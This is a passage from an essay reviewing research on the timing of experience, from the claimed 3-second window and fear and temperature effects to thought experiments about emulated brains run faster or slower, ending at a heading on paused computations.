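In the simplest task, people experience an interval and then try to reproduce it, usually by holding down a key. In 1868 Karl von Vierordt reported that people make short intervals too long and long ones too short. Between these is an *indifference point*, often near 3 seconds, where people are right on average. But answers also tend to drift towards the middle of the range tested, so using intervals from 1 to 5 seconds could itself produce an indifference point near 3. Pöppel accepts that the indifference point is partly an experimental artifact, but thinks it also reflects a basic process in the brain. He found no such drift with intervals of 10 to 15 seconds.

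In *Time window of 3 seconds in cognitive processing*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Pöppel, Zhao (2025) defends the window with two experiments first published in 2023 and 2024. In one, 42 students watched a progress bar or ring fill partway over 3 or 15 seconds, then held down a key for the same length of time. At 15 seconds, they held it for 0.62 seconds less after the bar than after the ring. At 3 seconds, the difference was 0.08 seconds and was not significant. Zhao concludes that the look of the display does not affect how people time intervals inside the window.

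However, 0.62 seconds is about 4 per cent of 15 seconds. The same proportion of 3 seconds is only 0.12 seconds, which a small experiment could easily miss. The extent to which the bar or ring filled changed the answers by 10 per cent at 15 seconds and by 18 per cent at 3 seconds, although the change at 3 seconds was not significant. The experiment also used no intervals between 3 and 15 seconds, so it could not locate a boundary.

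Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *The temporal transition zone*, varied the pause between hearing a tone and reproducing its length. People reproduced a 2-second tone as 1.94 seconds after a 1-second pause and as 2.09 seconds after a 2-second pause. With pauses of 4 seconds or more, their answers levelled off slightly higher. The rise did not appear when every pause lasted at least 5 seconds, so it was not just an effect of a pause being among the shortest in its set. The researchers take the rise as a sign of the 3-second window, but a memory that changes quickly at first and then more and more slowly would produce the same curve without any window.

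Distraction provides a more direct test. If the window is automatic, a second task should disturb people's timing of intervals longer than 3 seconds but not shorter ones. White cites one study that fits this prediction and three in which distraction had similar effects on short and long intervals, such as 2 and 5 seconds.

### Tapping in time with a beat

Mates and colleagues (1994) asked people to tap in time with tones 0.3 to 4.8 seconds apart. When the tones were up to 1.8 seconds apart, people tended to tap slightly before each tone, so they must have been predicting it. At longer intervals their timing became irregular, and many taps came late enough to be reactions to the tone. Pöppel takes this as evidence that people can prepare an action accurately only within the three-second window.

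Repp and Doggett (2007) found a similar change at about 2.5 seconds, but it disappeared when they told people to predict the tone instead of reacting to it. People had apparently chosen to react because predicting was harder and no more accurate. In another study, distraction reduced anticipatory tapping at intervals of 1.5 seconds or more, so an automatic window would last no longer than about 1.5 seconds.

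In Zhao's other experiment, the researchers recorded brain activity with MEG and analysed data from 11 people tapping at five speeds. The share of anticipatory taps fell as the interval between clicks grew. The strength of the beta rhythm (14 to 28 Hz) after each tap also varied with the interval and helped predict how far the tap was from the click. Zhao places the switch from predicting to reacting at about 3 seconds, but the experiment used no interval between 1.8 and 3 seconds, and the difference between those two intervals just missed significance (p = 0.051).

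### Ambiguous figures

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to face first one way and then the other. Pöppel and the psychologist Marc Wittmann have claimed that it reverses about every 3 seconds. *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements* (2020) cites averages of 2.0 to 3.2 seconds, but the six studies in White's table give averages of 4.4 to 7.5 seconds. A few long intervals can raise an average considerably, and in one study the most common intervals were 2 to 4 seconds, well below the average.

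The timing also depends on the display. When experimenters made the cube blink, the average time between reversals ranged from 1.6 seconds with gaps of 200 ms to 12.5 seconds with gaps of 800 ms. If a common mechanism set the timing, people who reverse quickly with one stimulus should also reverse quickly with others, but people's reversal rates for the cube did not correlate with their rates for a repeated pair of syllables that can be heard as either of two German words. White favours the explanation that the neurons supporting one interpretation tire until those supporting the other take over.

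### Speech, verse and embraces

Turner and Pöppel found in 1983 that readers in several languages almost always took 2 to 4 seconds to read a line of verse. Margret Schleidt and colleagues filmed everyday actions such as peeling, pouring and wiping in Europe, the Trobriand Islands, the Amazon and the Kalahari. The most common duration was 2 to 3 seconds everywhere, though some actions lasted 9 seconds. Nagy (2011), in *Sharing the moment*, found that embraces at the 2008 Olympics lasted about 3 seconds on average, and suggested that segments of this length are the building blocks of experience as people express it in behaviour. But embraces between competitors averaged 1.8 seconds, and those between a competitor and a coach averaged 3.8 seconds.

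*A universal of speech timing* (Inbar, Grossman and Landau, 2025), the largest recent study of speech, measured the rate of *intonation units*, stretches of speech that each have a single pitch contour, in 48 languages from 27 families. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Universal Rhythm Guides How We Speak* (2025), people produce one about every 1.6 seconds, with little variation between languages, cultures or ages. This is good evidence for a common rhythm in speech, but the interval is only about half as long as Pöppel's three-second window.

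All these figures depend on what researchers count as one unit. Chewing bursts averaged 2.9 seconds in a study that treated a pause of 1.5 seconds as the end of a burst, but 13 seconds in another that required a pause of 2 seconds. Kien and Kemp showed the same problem within a single set of recordings of people reading prose. When they counted a pause of about a quarter of a second as the end of a phrase, most phrases were short, and the distribution of durations peaked below 1 second. When they required a pause of 1 second, phrases lasting 8 to 10 seconds were as common as those lasting less than 2.

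### A typical duration without a timer

A peak at 2 to 3 seconds can arise even without a timing mechanism in the brain. Suppose people wipe tables with strokes of 0.8 seconds each and have a one in three chance of stopping after each stroke. Suppose also that a researcher counts only runs of at least three strokes, since Schleidt's group required at least three repetitions. The most common run in the data would then be three strokes long and last 2.4 seconds.

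| Strokes in the run | Duration | Share of counted runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 s | 33% |
| 4 | 3.2 s | 22% |
| 5 | 4.0 s | 15% |
| 6 to 11 | 4.8–8.8 s | 27% |
| 12 or more | 9.6 s or longer | 3% |

The most common duration is 2.4 seconds, and a few runs last more than 9 seconds, much like the durations in the real recordings. The peak appears because the researcher left out the shorter runs. The chance of stopping never changes in this example, but if a 3-second mechanism ended the runs, that chance would rise sharply as 3 seconds approached. Researchers could test for such a mechanism by reporting how the chance of stopping changes during a run.

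The rule cannot explain the durations of actions that people did only once. But for arm movements alone, the median was 2.8 seconds for repetitive actions and 1.8 seconds for the rest, which the rule might help to explain. The group left out eating, working, scratching, games and ritual dances because of "probable outside influences". The people who timed the actions knew the hypothesis.

### Scrambled films

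Fairhall, Albi and Melcher (2014), in *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences*, tested the three-second window with silent film clips lasting 12.8 seconds. They cut each clip into pieces of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and shuffled the pieces within stretches of a fixed length. If the brain combines everything within about 3 seconds, viewers should cope fairly well when the stretches are shorter than that, and much less well when they are longer.

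Fifteen people used a nine-point scale to rate how hard the clips were to follow. Difficulty increased most when the stretches grew from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds. In a second experiment with 28 other people, the largest increase came between 2.0 and 2.8 seconds and was about twice the next largest. The effects were modest. In the first experiment, average ratings for the different lengths spanned only about 1.5 points.

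Fairhall and colleagues' experiment with shuffled films is better evidence than the length of an embrace, because the task requires people to combine information over time and the experimenters controlled the length of the shuffled stretches. But the shots in the films lasted 2.78 seconds on average. Longer stretches more often contain pieces of two shots, and shuffling mixes them together. The jump between 2 and 3 seconds remained after the researchers corrected for the amount of visual change and the number of cuts, but this correction may not have accounted for the extra difficulty of following two scenes at once. Repeating the experiment with long, unbroken shots would test this, since a limit in the brain should still produce the jump.

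### White's alternative

White reviewed eight kinds of evidence and found no common duration. In studies where people divided films of behaviour or moving shapes into the smallest units that seemed natural, the 18 averages White lists ranged from 3.5 to 19.1 seconds. When people mentally grouped steady beats into a rhythm, their groups lasted about 2.4 seconds at one beat per second but 1.1 seconds at five, although a fixed window should give the same length at both speeds. The two most consistent values were about 1.5 seconds, the longest gap between beats at which people still hear such a rhythm, and about 5 seconds, the average time between reversals of the Necker cube.

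White also argues that most of these tasks do not measure integration. Tapping depends on timing and movement, and how long someone peels bark may depend on when the bark breaks. In one clear case of integration, people combine information over up to about 3 seconds to detect movement hidden in visual noise. White attributes this duration to the time needed to pick out a weak signal.

White proposes replacing the 3-second window with an *envelope of integration*, in which many processes combine information over different lengths of time and the brain joins their results into one picture of what is going on. In speech, for example, different brain areas combine sounds into words, words into sentences and sentences into a story. When experimenters changed the speed of a recorded story, the time over which each area combined information stretched or shrank to match, although this began to break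 down at double speed. White therefore thinks the limits on integration depend mainly on the amount of information rather than on time. White later described the perceived present as a structure of information, not a moment in time.

This fits the wide spread of values, but it is harder to test than a fixed window. White also acknowledges that little is known about how the brain joins the results. Defenders of the window still cite much of the same evidence. *Sub- and Supra-Second Timing in Auditory Perception* (2022), for example, lists speech, tapping, reproduced intervals and ambiguous figures as support.

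### Functional moments, experienced moments and mental presence

Wittmann (2011) distinguishes three levels in *Moments in Time*. A *functional moment* lasts milliseconds, and people perceive no order among the events within it. An *experienced moment* lasts up to a few seconds and gives the sense of now. *Mental presence* lasts longer and depends on working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. Someone listening to a friend might hear two clicks of the tongue as one in a functional moment, take in a phrase in an experienced moment, and keep track of the conversation through mental presence.

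In 2014 Wittmann and the philosopher Carlos Montemayor set the lower limit of the experienced moment at 300 to 500 ms and the upper limit at about 3 seconds. They described the third level as a person's sense of their own life story. White objects that the range for the experienced moment is so wide that almost any integration lasting between a third of a second and 3 seconds would count as support for it. White also points out that they do not explain how integration within one experienced moment differs from the links between one moment and the next.

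### Working memory and the specious present

The best evidence for a limit near 3 seconds comes from memory for language. When people cannot rehearse what they have just heard, they forget it quickly, and about half of the loss occurs in the first 3 seconds. They also forget the exact form of a sentence much sooner than its meaning. Roll and colleagues (2012) presented three clauses over 2.7, 4.0 or 8.1 seconds. Brain responses suggested that people inserted a phrase boundary about every 2.7 seconds, however many clauses they had heard. This regular interval seems to conflict with the finding that spans vary with the speed of a story, but both could be true if memory for exact words fades at a fixed rate while the grouping of meaning adapts to the speaker.

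A fading memory would give speakers and poets a good reason to keep phrases and lines short, but it would not explain how long embraces last or how often the Necker cube appears to reverse. It also would not mean that experience has a fixed window, because people can hold words in mind for much longer by rehearsing them.

Like James's estimate of a dozen seconds, the 3-second figure may reflect how much people can remember rather than the length of the specious present. At the end of a 3-second line of verse, a listener can usually repeat the first word, but may no longer feel that they are hearing it. *Time Flows With the Changing of Events* (2026) classes holding the words of the current sentence in mind as working memory. None of the experiments above asked people whether the start of an interval, phrase or film clip still seemed present at its end. Memory for phrases could therefore have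 a 3-second limit even if the specious present lasted only half a second.

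## Experienced duration in danger, under temperature change and in fast animals

People who survive accidents often say that time slowed down. One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour, recalled that "it seemed like five minutes before the car came to a stop", although it took a few seconds. If the whole mind had sped up, the student should also have seen finer detail in time, as a high-speed camera records it. The windows described so far come from nervous systems running at normal speed. Danger, heat, cold and differences between species can help test whether resolution and duration change together when that speed changes.

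*Judged duration* is how long someone believes an event lasted, and *felt duration* is how long it seemed to last while it was happening. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, notes that almost all published experiments measure judged duration. The two can vary independently. For sounds of up to half a minute, people's reports of how fast time was passing were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sounds lasted.

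### A fall of two and a half seconds

Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested the comparison between frightened perception and a slow-motion camera. At an amusement park in Dallas, participants fell backwards 31 metres from a tower and landed in a net after 2.49 seconds.

Each participant wore a forearm display of small lights, which alternated a digit with its negative, in which the lit and unlit dots swap places. People can read the digit when the alternation is slow, but at higher speeds the two patterns fuse into a uniform field. Before the fall, the researchers shortened the alternation period in steps of 6 ms until the person could no longer read the digits. The average threshold was 47 ms for 13 people tested by day and 33 ms for 7 tested at night. During the fall, the period was 6 ms shorter than the person's own threshold,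 so reading the digits required better temporal resolution than the person had shown before the fall.

Seven participants also used a stopwatch to estimate how long the fall lasted. They first watched someone else fall, then imagined falling themselves and timed it at 2.17 seconds on average. After their own fall, they timed it from memory at 2.96 seconds, 36 per cent longer. They had underestimated the actual duration by 13 per cent beforehand and overestimated it by 19 per cent afterwards.

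If vision had sped up by 36 per cent, participants should have scored about 79 per cent on the digits. They scored far lower, and no better than people who did the same test on the ground. A gain of about 15 per cent would have brought the display back to the average daytime threshold. Fear might have hidden a real gain by distracting people, but the distraction would have had to cancel the gain almost exactly.

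Stetson and colleagues conclude that subjective time does not slow down as a whole. They suggest that fear creates richer memories, which make the event seem longer in retrospect. The experiment supports the first claim well, at least for vision, but did not test the second. Participants made all their estimates before or after the fall, so the estimates cannot show whether the fall felt long at the time or only seemed long in memory. The evidence for the longer duration is also weaker than the evidence on resolution. It comes from seven people, who all made the two estimates in the same order, and the difference was significant in a one-tailed test (p < 0.03) but might not have been in a two-tailed test at the usual 0.05 cut-off.

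Strong emotion does not always make time seem longer. The review *The mind's clock in sport* describes novice skydivers who judged their jump to be longer if they had been more afraid and shorter if they had been more excited. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* reports a different pattern. In *Emotional pictures and time*, arousing pictures changed people's judgements of how fast time was passing but not of how long the pictures lasted, which is another reason to distinguish felt duration from judged duration.

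### Fever, hot baths and cold water

Heat speeds up chemical reactions, so a change in body temperature might change the speed of the nervous system more directly than fear does. In the 1930s the physiologist Hudson Hoagland had his feverish wife count to 60 at what she judged to be one per second. The higher her temperature, the sooner she finished. Someone who counts faster counts more seconds during an outside event, so the event should seem to last longer.

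Hoagland and Perkins (1935) argued that a single "master" chemical reaction controls our estimates of short intervals. They gave its activation energy, a measure of sensitivity to temperature, as 24,000 calories. The figure for the heartbeat was 29,400, which suggests that people do not time intervals by their pulse. A rise from 37 to 39 °C would speed up counting by about 28 per cent under the standard formula for reaction rates, so a count that normally takes 60 seconds would take 47.

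In *Feeling the heat* (1995), Wearden and Penton-Voak reviewed experiments from 1927 to 1993. In almost all of them, subjective time ran faster when body temperature rose above normal, and higher temperatures generally had larger effects. Few experimenters had cooled people, but those who did mostly found that subjective time ran slower. *Frequency matters* (Hines, Poulter and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for two of the best-known experiments. The table compares these figures with the change that Hoagland's value would predict.

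| Experiment | Change in temperature | Interval produced | Change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock, heated helmet, 1 second | +0.8 °C | 0.98 s instead of 1.06 s | −7% | −10% |
| Hancock, heated helmet, 41 seconds | +0.8 °C | 40.0 s instead of 46.0 s | −13% | −10% |
| Baddeley, divers in cold water, 1 minute | −1.3 °C | 70 s instead of 64 s | +9% | +18% |

The effects always go in the predicted direction, but their sizes do not fit a single chemical reaction. A single clock running faster should shorten intervals of 1 second and 41 seconds by the same percentage.

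Wearden and Penton-Voak thought the most promising explanation was that heat makes people more aroused. Baddeley's divers provide some evidence against this. Their counting speed correlated more strongly with their temperature (a median of 0.5 across 20 divers) than with their heart rate (0.2), though heart rate is only one sign of arousal.

In *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019) tested whether heat speeds up other mental processes too. They put people up to the neck in water at 38 °C or in cooler water. Participants pressed a button twice to reproduce an interval they had learned. They also picked the faster of two flickering squares before a deadline equal to that interval. By the end of the hot session, their intervals were shorter and their choices were faster and less accurate than before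 they got into the water.

If the whole brain had sped up, people should have gathered evidence about the squares faster. The researchers fitted a model of decision-making to the choices and found no systematic change in that rate. In hot water, people settled for less evidence, as they would if the deadline seemed to come sooner. Those whose intervals had shortened most tended to gather evidence more slowly. Heat therefore seems to change people's timing without speeding up everything else in proportion.

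### Cooling a single circuit

*Uniform scaling* means multiplying the speed of every process in a system by the same factor, so the ratios between their durations stay the same. Experimenters have come closest to this by cooling small parts of an animal's brain.

A male zebra finch sings a motif of 0.5 to 1 second, made of syllables of about 100 ms that contain details as short as 10 ms. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, attached a small electric cooler over HVC, a brain area that controls song. When they cooled HVC, the motif became longer in all ten birds, by between 17 and 45 per cent, while the sound of the syllables hardly changed. Over the first 6.5 °C of cooling, the motif lengthened roughly in proportion to the drop in temperature, and the stretch was similar at every timescale:

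| Part of the song | Average lengthening per degree of cooling |
|---|---|
| Details within a syllable | 2.9% |
| Start of one syllable to start of the next | 3.1% |
| Silent gaps between syllables | 3.7% |
| Start of one motif to start of the next | 3.2% |

Cooling a second area, RA, which receives signals from HVC, had no detectable effect on the song's timing, even though a drop of 10 °C cut its neurons' resting activity by a factor of 2.5. The song's speed therefore depends on the speed of particular circuits, not on how fast neurons fire in general.

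Cooling can slow a neural circuit's output almost uniformly even though it slows the underlying processes by different amounts. Banerjee, Egger and Long (2021), in *Using focal cooling to link neural dynamics and behavior*, describe a group of about 30 neurons that drives a crab's stomach muscles. When the group is cooled from 23 to 15 °C, its rhythm slows to about half speed, but its neurons keep nearly the same relative timing. Based on the paper's figures, the same cooling would slow some of the underlying processes by a factor of about 1.5 and others by 2.4.

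In *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, canaries' syllables stretched as HVC cooled by up to 5 °C, but with further cooling many complex syllables broke into shorter pieces. The effect also depends on which brain area experimenters cool. When Banerjee and colleagues cooled part of the motor cortex in singing mice, the songs lasted longer but the individual notes did not. In awake surgical patients, cooling an area at the front of the brain slowed their recital of the days of the week, while cooling the primary motor cortex made their speech less clear.

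Rats' judgements of intervals are closer to a measure of how long something seems to last than songs and speech, which are actions and don't measure it. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, recorded from the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and found that its activity ran through its usual sequence faster when a rat judged an interval to be longer. In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) trained rats to classify the gap between two tones as shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds, then changed the temperature of the striatum to test whether the speed of this sequence affects the judgement. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *The Timekeeper Within* (2023), cooling the striatum made rats more likely to answer "short", and warming it made them more likely to answer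 "long". In anaesthetised rats, cooling slowed the pattern of striatal activity and warming sped it up, without disrupting the pattern.

The rats' movements did not slow down or speed up in the same way. Their judgements changed because activity in the striatum had changed speed while the tones, and most of the brain, had not. If the experimenters had also lengthened the interval between the tones by the same factor as the striatal activity, the striatum would have been in its usual state at the second tone, and the rat should have answered as usual. The experiments approach uniform scaling only within one circuit. They also measured choices, which could change without any change in how long the interval felt.

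Cold-blooded animals come closer to showing what happens when a whole nervous system speeds up or slows down, because all of it warms and cools with the air. Field crickets chirp faster in warmer air, so regularly that people can use the chirps to estimate the temperature, but crickets can't report how long a period of time seemed to them.

### Flicker fusion across species

Some species have much faster vision than we do. Humans see a flickering light as steady at about 60 flashes per second (60 Hz), a threshold called the flicker-fusion rate. Mogensen puts this rate at 146 Hz for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and at 200 to 350 Hz for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. An assassin fly needs only 6 to 9 ms to process an image and prepare a response, whereas human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 ms just to begin signalling to the brain. In 2013 Healy and colleagues reported that, among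 vertebrates, small animals with fast metabolisms tend to have the highest flicker-fusion rates.

There are several reasons not to conclude that a minute lasts 2.4 times as long for a flycatcher as for a human (146 ÷ 60).

Flicker fusion measures the temporal resolution of one sense. Human hearing has a finer resolution than even a bee's vision, while human vision is far coarser. If resolution set the pace of experience, a sound should seem to last many times longer than a light of the same duration. Flicker fusion also changes with viewing conditions. In the free-fall study, thresholds were about 30 per cent lower at night than by day, presumably because the lights stood out better in the dark.

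Parts of the visual system can also respond to flicker that an animal does not see. Stetson and colleagues cite recordings from cats in which retinal cells followed flicker at 95 to 120 Hz, and from monkeys in which neurons in the temporal cortex followed complex images at 72 Hz. A measurement from an animal's eye could therefore overstate the fastest flicker the animal can see. A behavioural test avoids this problem, but it shows only that the animal can tell flickering light from steady light. The animal might do so without experiencing the flashes one by one, just as people locate a sound using microsecond differences in when it reaches each ear.

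### The alpha rhythm as a clock

In the *pacemaker model* of timing, which the psychologist Michel Treisman proposed in 1963, the brain produces regular pulses and judges an interval by counting them. Treisman later suggested that the alpha rhythm drives the pulses. A rhythm of 10 Hz would produce 6 pulses in 600 ms. If it sped up to 12 Hz, it would produce 7.2 in the same time, as many as it normally produces in 720 ms, so the interval should seem longer.

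Mioni and colleagues tested this in 2020 with tACS. People learned a 600 ms interval and then judged whether other intervals matched it, while a current over the visual areas alternated at their individual alpha frequency or 2 Hz above or below it. Intervals seemed longer with the faster current and shorter with the slower one, as the model predicts. But the researchers did not record EEG during the stimulation, so they could not check whether the alpha rhythm had changed speed. The current might also have stimulated the retina and provided an external beat. A later experiment by Mokhtarinejad and colleagues, with a 1-second interval, did not replicate the effect.

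Frisoni, Tarasi and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between individual alpha frequency and time perception*, looked instead at natural differences in alpha frequency between people. Fifty people saw two checkerboards in succession and said which had lasted longer. One lasted 100 ms in one task and 500 ms in another, and the other was 10 to 90 per cent shorter or longer. People with faster alpha rhythms could detect smaller differences. The correlation was about −0.4 at central electrodes in the 100 ms task and weaker in the 500 ms task. Alpha frequency did not predict whether people overestimated or underestimated durations, and the data were 4 to 5 times as likely if there was no such relationship as if there was one.

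Frisoni and colleagues take this as evidence against the pacemaker and for the idea that alpha samples the input. The result is consistent with resolution and judged duration being separate, but their task was unlikely to reveal a fast pacemaker. A person whose pacemaker always runs 20 per cent fast will count 20 per cent more pulses for both checkerboards, so their comparison will not change. A faster pacemaker would also measure each interval in finer units, which could explain the better discrimination. Mioni and colleagues' design is more suitable, provided that people learn the standard interval at their normal alpha speed and the current then changes that speed.

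### Two theories of felt duration

Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use the pace of thought to explain why time seems to slow in emergencies. On their view, people are aware of both outside events and their own mental activity, so if they think much faster than usual while a car skids, the skid seems slow in comparison. Phillips holds that people are directly aware of their thoughts, whereas Arstila holds that they notice the change indirectly, for example because they can shift attention or start new actions more often. Buckley (2014) explains in *Slow time perception can be learned* that both reject the ideas that the senses record more data or that memory stores it more densely. Most of the accident survivors Noyes and Kletti interviewed in the 1970s reported that their thoughts had sped up.

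This theory predicts that danger need not improve resolution, which fits the free-fall result. It is less clear how well the theory fits the effects of temperature. If heat speeds up thought, it should make time seem slow, but the people in hot water did not gather evidence faster. A defender could reply that gathering evidence about two flickering squares is not conscious thinking. The rats' judgements also depended on the pace of an internal process relative to outside events, but nothing suggests that the activity in their striatum was conscious thought.

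The theory is hardest to apply to other species. We have no unit for amounts of thought, so we can't say that a flycatcher does more thinking per second than a person. A high flicker-fusion rate doesn't help, because it measures vision rather than thinking.

Carla Merino-Rajme's *quantum theory* instead relies on perceptual frames. On this theory, experience consists of separate units, or quanta, that each fill one specious present and seem to last one unit of time. People form a rough impression of how many quanta an event took, and that number is the event's felt duration. More quanta per second would make everything seem to last longer.

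The free-fall result counts against the theory as an explanation of slow time in danger if shorter quanta also bring finer resolution, but they need not. In the two-stage model, fine timing happens in unconscious processing, and a percept forms only every few hundred milliseconds. With 450 ms windows, a 2.49-second fall would contain between five and six percepts. Even if fear raised that to seven or eight, the digits on the wrist could remain just as hard to read.

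This defence makes flicker fusion useless as a measure of quanta, and the human figures support this conclusion. Flicker at 60 Hz has a period of 17 ms, while the proposed perceptual frames last from about 75 ms to 450 ms. A species could therefore have a much higher fusion rate than ours but the same number of quanta per second.

Critics also doubt that people can sense how many quanta have passed, since experience does not seem to come in pieces. Mogensen suggests that the number of quanta could determine felt duration even if nobody noticed them. People would sense that time had slowed because they could suddenly see finer detail. This version cannot explain the free-fall experiment, in which people saw no finer detail. Mogensen allows that the pace of thought may explain emergencies, while the number of quanta explains cases in which resolution changes.

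Mogensen proposes finding what quantity changes in an individual when time seems slow, and then comparing its normal level across species. The comparison has to be indirect because a flycatcher that always sees at 146 Hz presumably never finds the world slow. For the flicker fusion rate to be that quantity, time would have to seem slower to a person whenever their fusion rate rose. None of the experiments on danger, heat or the alpha rhythm has shown this.

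## Thought experiments about an emulated brain run faster or slower

Experimenters can slow one circuit in a bird's brain by cooling it, but they cannot slow down or speed up a whole human nervous system. A computer could in principle change the speed of an *emulated brain*, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its processing. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky outline how engineers might make one by preserving a brain, slicing it thinly, scanning the slices, and using models of each type of neuron and synapse to turn the resulting map into a program. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and nobody knows whether the program would be conscious. Philosophers who use the idea to think about time usually assume that it would be, and ask whether its speed would affect what it experienced.

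### Uniform scaling at 1,000 times normal speed

Uniform scaling changes every duration by the same factor and leaves the ratios between them as they were.

| Process | Normal speed | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle of a 10 Hz alpha rhythm | 100 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Gap at which two flashes fuse half the time | 50 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Longest window in the vernier experiments | 450 ms | 0.45 ms |
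| A spoken phrase | 3 s | 3 ms |
| A year of life | 365 days | 8.8 hours |

In both columns, the vernier window lasts 4.5 alpha cycles and is nine times as long as the fusion threshold. If the emulation's body and surroundings are part of the same program, two simulated flashes that would have been 50 ms apart are now 0.05 ms apart, but the visual system also works 1,000 times faster, so it fuses or separates them exactly as before. This holds whether or not the alpha rhythm is involved in fusion.

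Much larger factors may be physically possible. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that a machine the size of a brain could compute a million times faster than a brain. It would complete a year of thought in 31 seconds.

### A fast mind in an unscaled world

If the fast emulation is connected to a camera and microphone in an ordinary room, one second in the room corresponds to 17 minutes for the emulation. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, someone drops a coffee mug, and the emulation finishes the newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug falls. A one-metre fall would last about seven and a half minutes for the emulation.

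Two flashes 50 ms apart would seem 50 seconds apart to the emulation. It could easily tell them apart, but it probably would not see one follow the other, because 50 seconds is about four times even James's upper limit for the specious present. A note with 440 vibrations a second would reach it as one vibration every 2.3 seconds, which is too slow to have a pitch. If someone spoke from two metres away, the sound would arrive 6 ms after the light. To the emulation this would be a delay of 6 seconds, far outside the window in which people combine a voice with moving lips.

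An emulation running at a thousandth of normal speed would have the opposite problem. Twenty-four hours would seem to it to last about 86 seconds, and a falling mug would move too quickly for it to see.

These differences don't show that speed by itself alters experience, because the timing of the emulation's input has also changed relative to its processing. The same was true of the rats when experimenters cooled their striatum but left the tones unchanged. To isolate the effect of speed, we have to speed up or slow down the surroundings by the same factor as the emulation. Mogensen points out that time should then seem neither fast nor slow to the emulation.

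### Clock duration, ratios and causal order

Philosophers could take three positions on which facts about timing determine an experience. The first is that *clock duration* matters, meaning how many seconds the underlying processes take. The second is that only the ratios between those durations matter. The third is that only *causal order* matters, meaning which state leads to which, however long each one lasts. The table shows when each position allows the experience to change.

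| What happens to the emulation | Clock duration | Ratios | Causal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything runs 1,000 times faster | Could change | Same | Same |
| One simulated second takes 1 ms to compute and the next takes 5 ms | Could change | Could change | Same |
| The program stops for a thousand years, then resumes | Could change | Could change | Same |

The second row describes how real computers often behave, because some stretches of a simulation need more calculation than others. In a brain, uneven timing would cause errors. If only the delay in a Reichardt motion detector grew longer, for example, the detector would respond to a different speed. In a digital emulation, the delay is a number in the program, such as 75 steps of one simulated millisecond each, so the detector's output is the same however long the computer takes to calculate each step. A computer can therefore change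 the ratios without changing what causes what, which a brain cannot do.

The clock-duration position could also mean either that speed changes what an experience is like or that it changes only how much experience there is. On the second reading, a sped-up life could feel the same at every point and still contain less experience because it ends sooner.

### The argument for sameness

Suppose an emulated brain is run twice, the second time 1,000 times faster, with its simulated surroundings sped up to match. Both runs go through the same states in the same order, so the emulation gives the same reports, forms the same memories and makes the same judgements of duration in each. If someone in the simulated world asks how long a song lasted, it will answer "three minutes" both times. The emulation cannot discover its speed by any test within that world, because every clock there has changed speed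 too. If two experiences can differ only in ways that the subject could notice, the two runs must involve the same experiences.

The last premise is the weak point. If experiences are physical states, they might differ in ways the subject cannot detect, as some philosophers say about colour phi. Matching reports are also poor evidence here, because they result from running the same program and would match even if neither run were conscious.

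A gradual version of the argument, modelled on a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, tries to support the premise. In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. He argued that experience is unlikely to fade away or suddenly vanish while the person continues to think and speak normally. Suppose, similarly, that an engineer makes the emulation 1 per cent faster at each step, so that it runs 1,000 times faster after just under 700 steps. If the fast emulation has no experience, or a very different kind, then the change happens either at one particular step or gradually. A 1 per cent difference seems far too small to cause a sudden change, and a gradual change would mean that an apparently rational subject keeps insisting that nothing is different while its experience changes.

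The speed version avoids one objection to the original. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes the philosopher Rosa Cao's argument that a silicon part could not take over a neuron's job, because it would have to respond to many different chemicals, in ways that depend on its history, and constantly change its own connections. Speeding up an emulation does not require replacing any parts, so Cao's argument applies to making the emulation but not to speeding it up.

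The gradual argument gives some support to the claim that the *character* of experience stays the same, but it does not show that the *amount* does. Each step shortens the experience by about 1 per cent in clock time, with no sudden jump. The subject makes no mistake either, because its reports are about simulated minutes, not outside ones.

The emulation's reports would also stay the same if the computer ran unevenly or stopped for a thousand years. Anyone who thinks a uniform change of speed preserves experience only because the computation is the same should therefore think experience is preserved in these cases too. That means accepting that the timing of experience depends on the causal order of the computation's steps, not on the ratios between their durations, which some supporters of the argument may not want to accept.

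### Tasks with timing built in

The sameness argument assumes that a computation stays the same at any speed. Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, argue that some computations do not. For example, the Atari 2600, a home games console, had to draw the maze of *Pac-Man* while the television's electron beam swept across the screen, one line every 63.6 microseconds. For each line, the program set up the left half of the picture, then changed the settings just before the beam reached the right half. Changing them too early or too late spoiled the picture.

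Engineers call this *real-time computing*. Ritchie and Klein argue that correct timing is part of the task, so a list of operations in the right order does not fully explain how the console succeeds. They suggest that the brain may be a real-time system too. A person catching a ball has to close their hand at the right moment, and an emulation running 1,000 times too fast would close an ordinary robot hand long before the ball arrived.

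But Ritchie and Klein also say that the other systems a computer connects to help set its deadlines. If the television drew a line every 63.6 nanoseconds, a console running 1,000 times faster would meet every deadline. Likewise, an emulated hand would still catch an emulated ball if both sped up with the brain. Their argument therefore counts against ignoring timing, but not against scaling a brain and its surroundings by the same factor. It also concerns how systems succeed at tasks, and having an experience may not be a task with a deadline.

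### Paused computations

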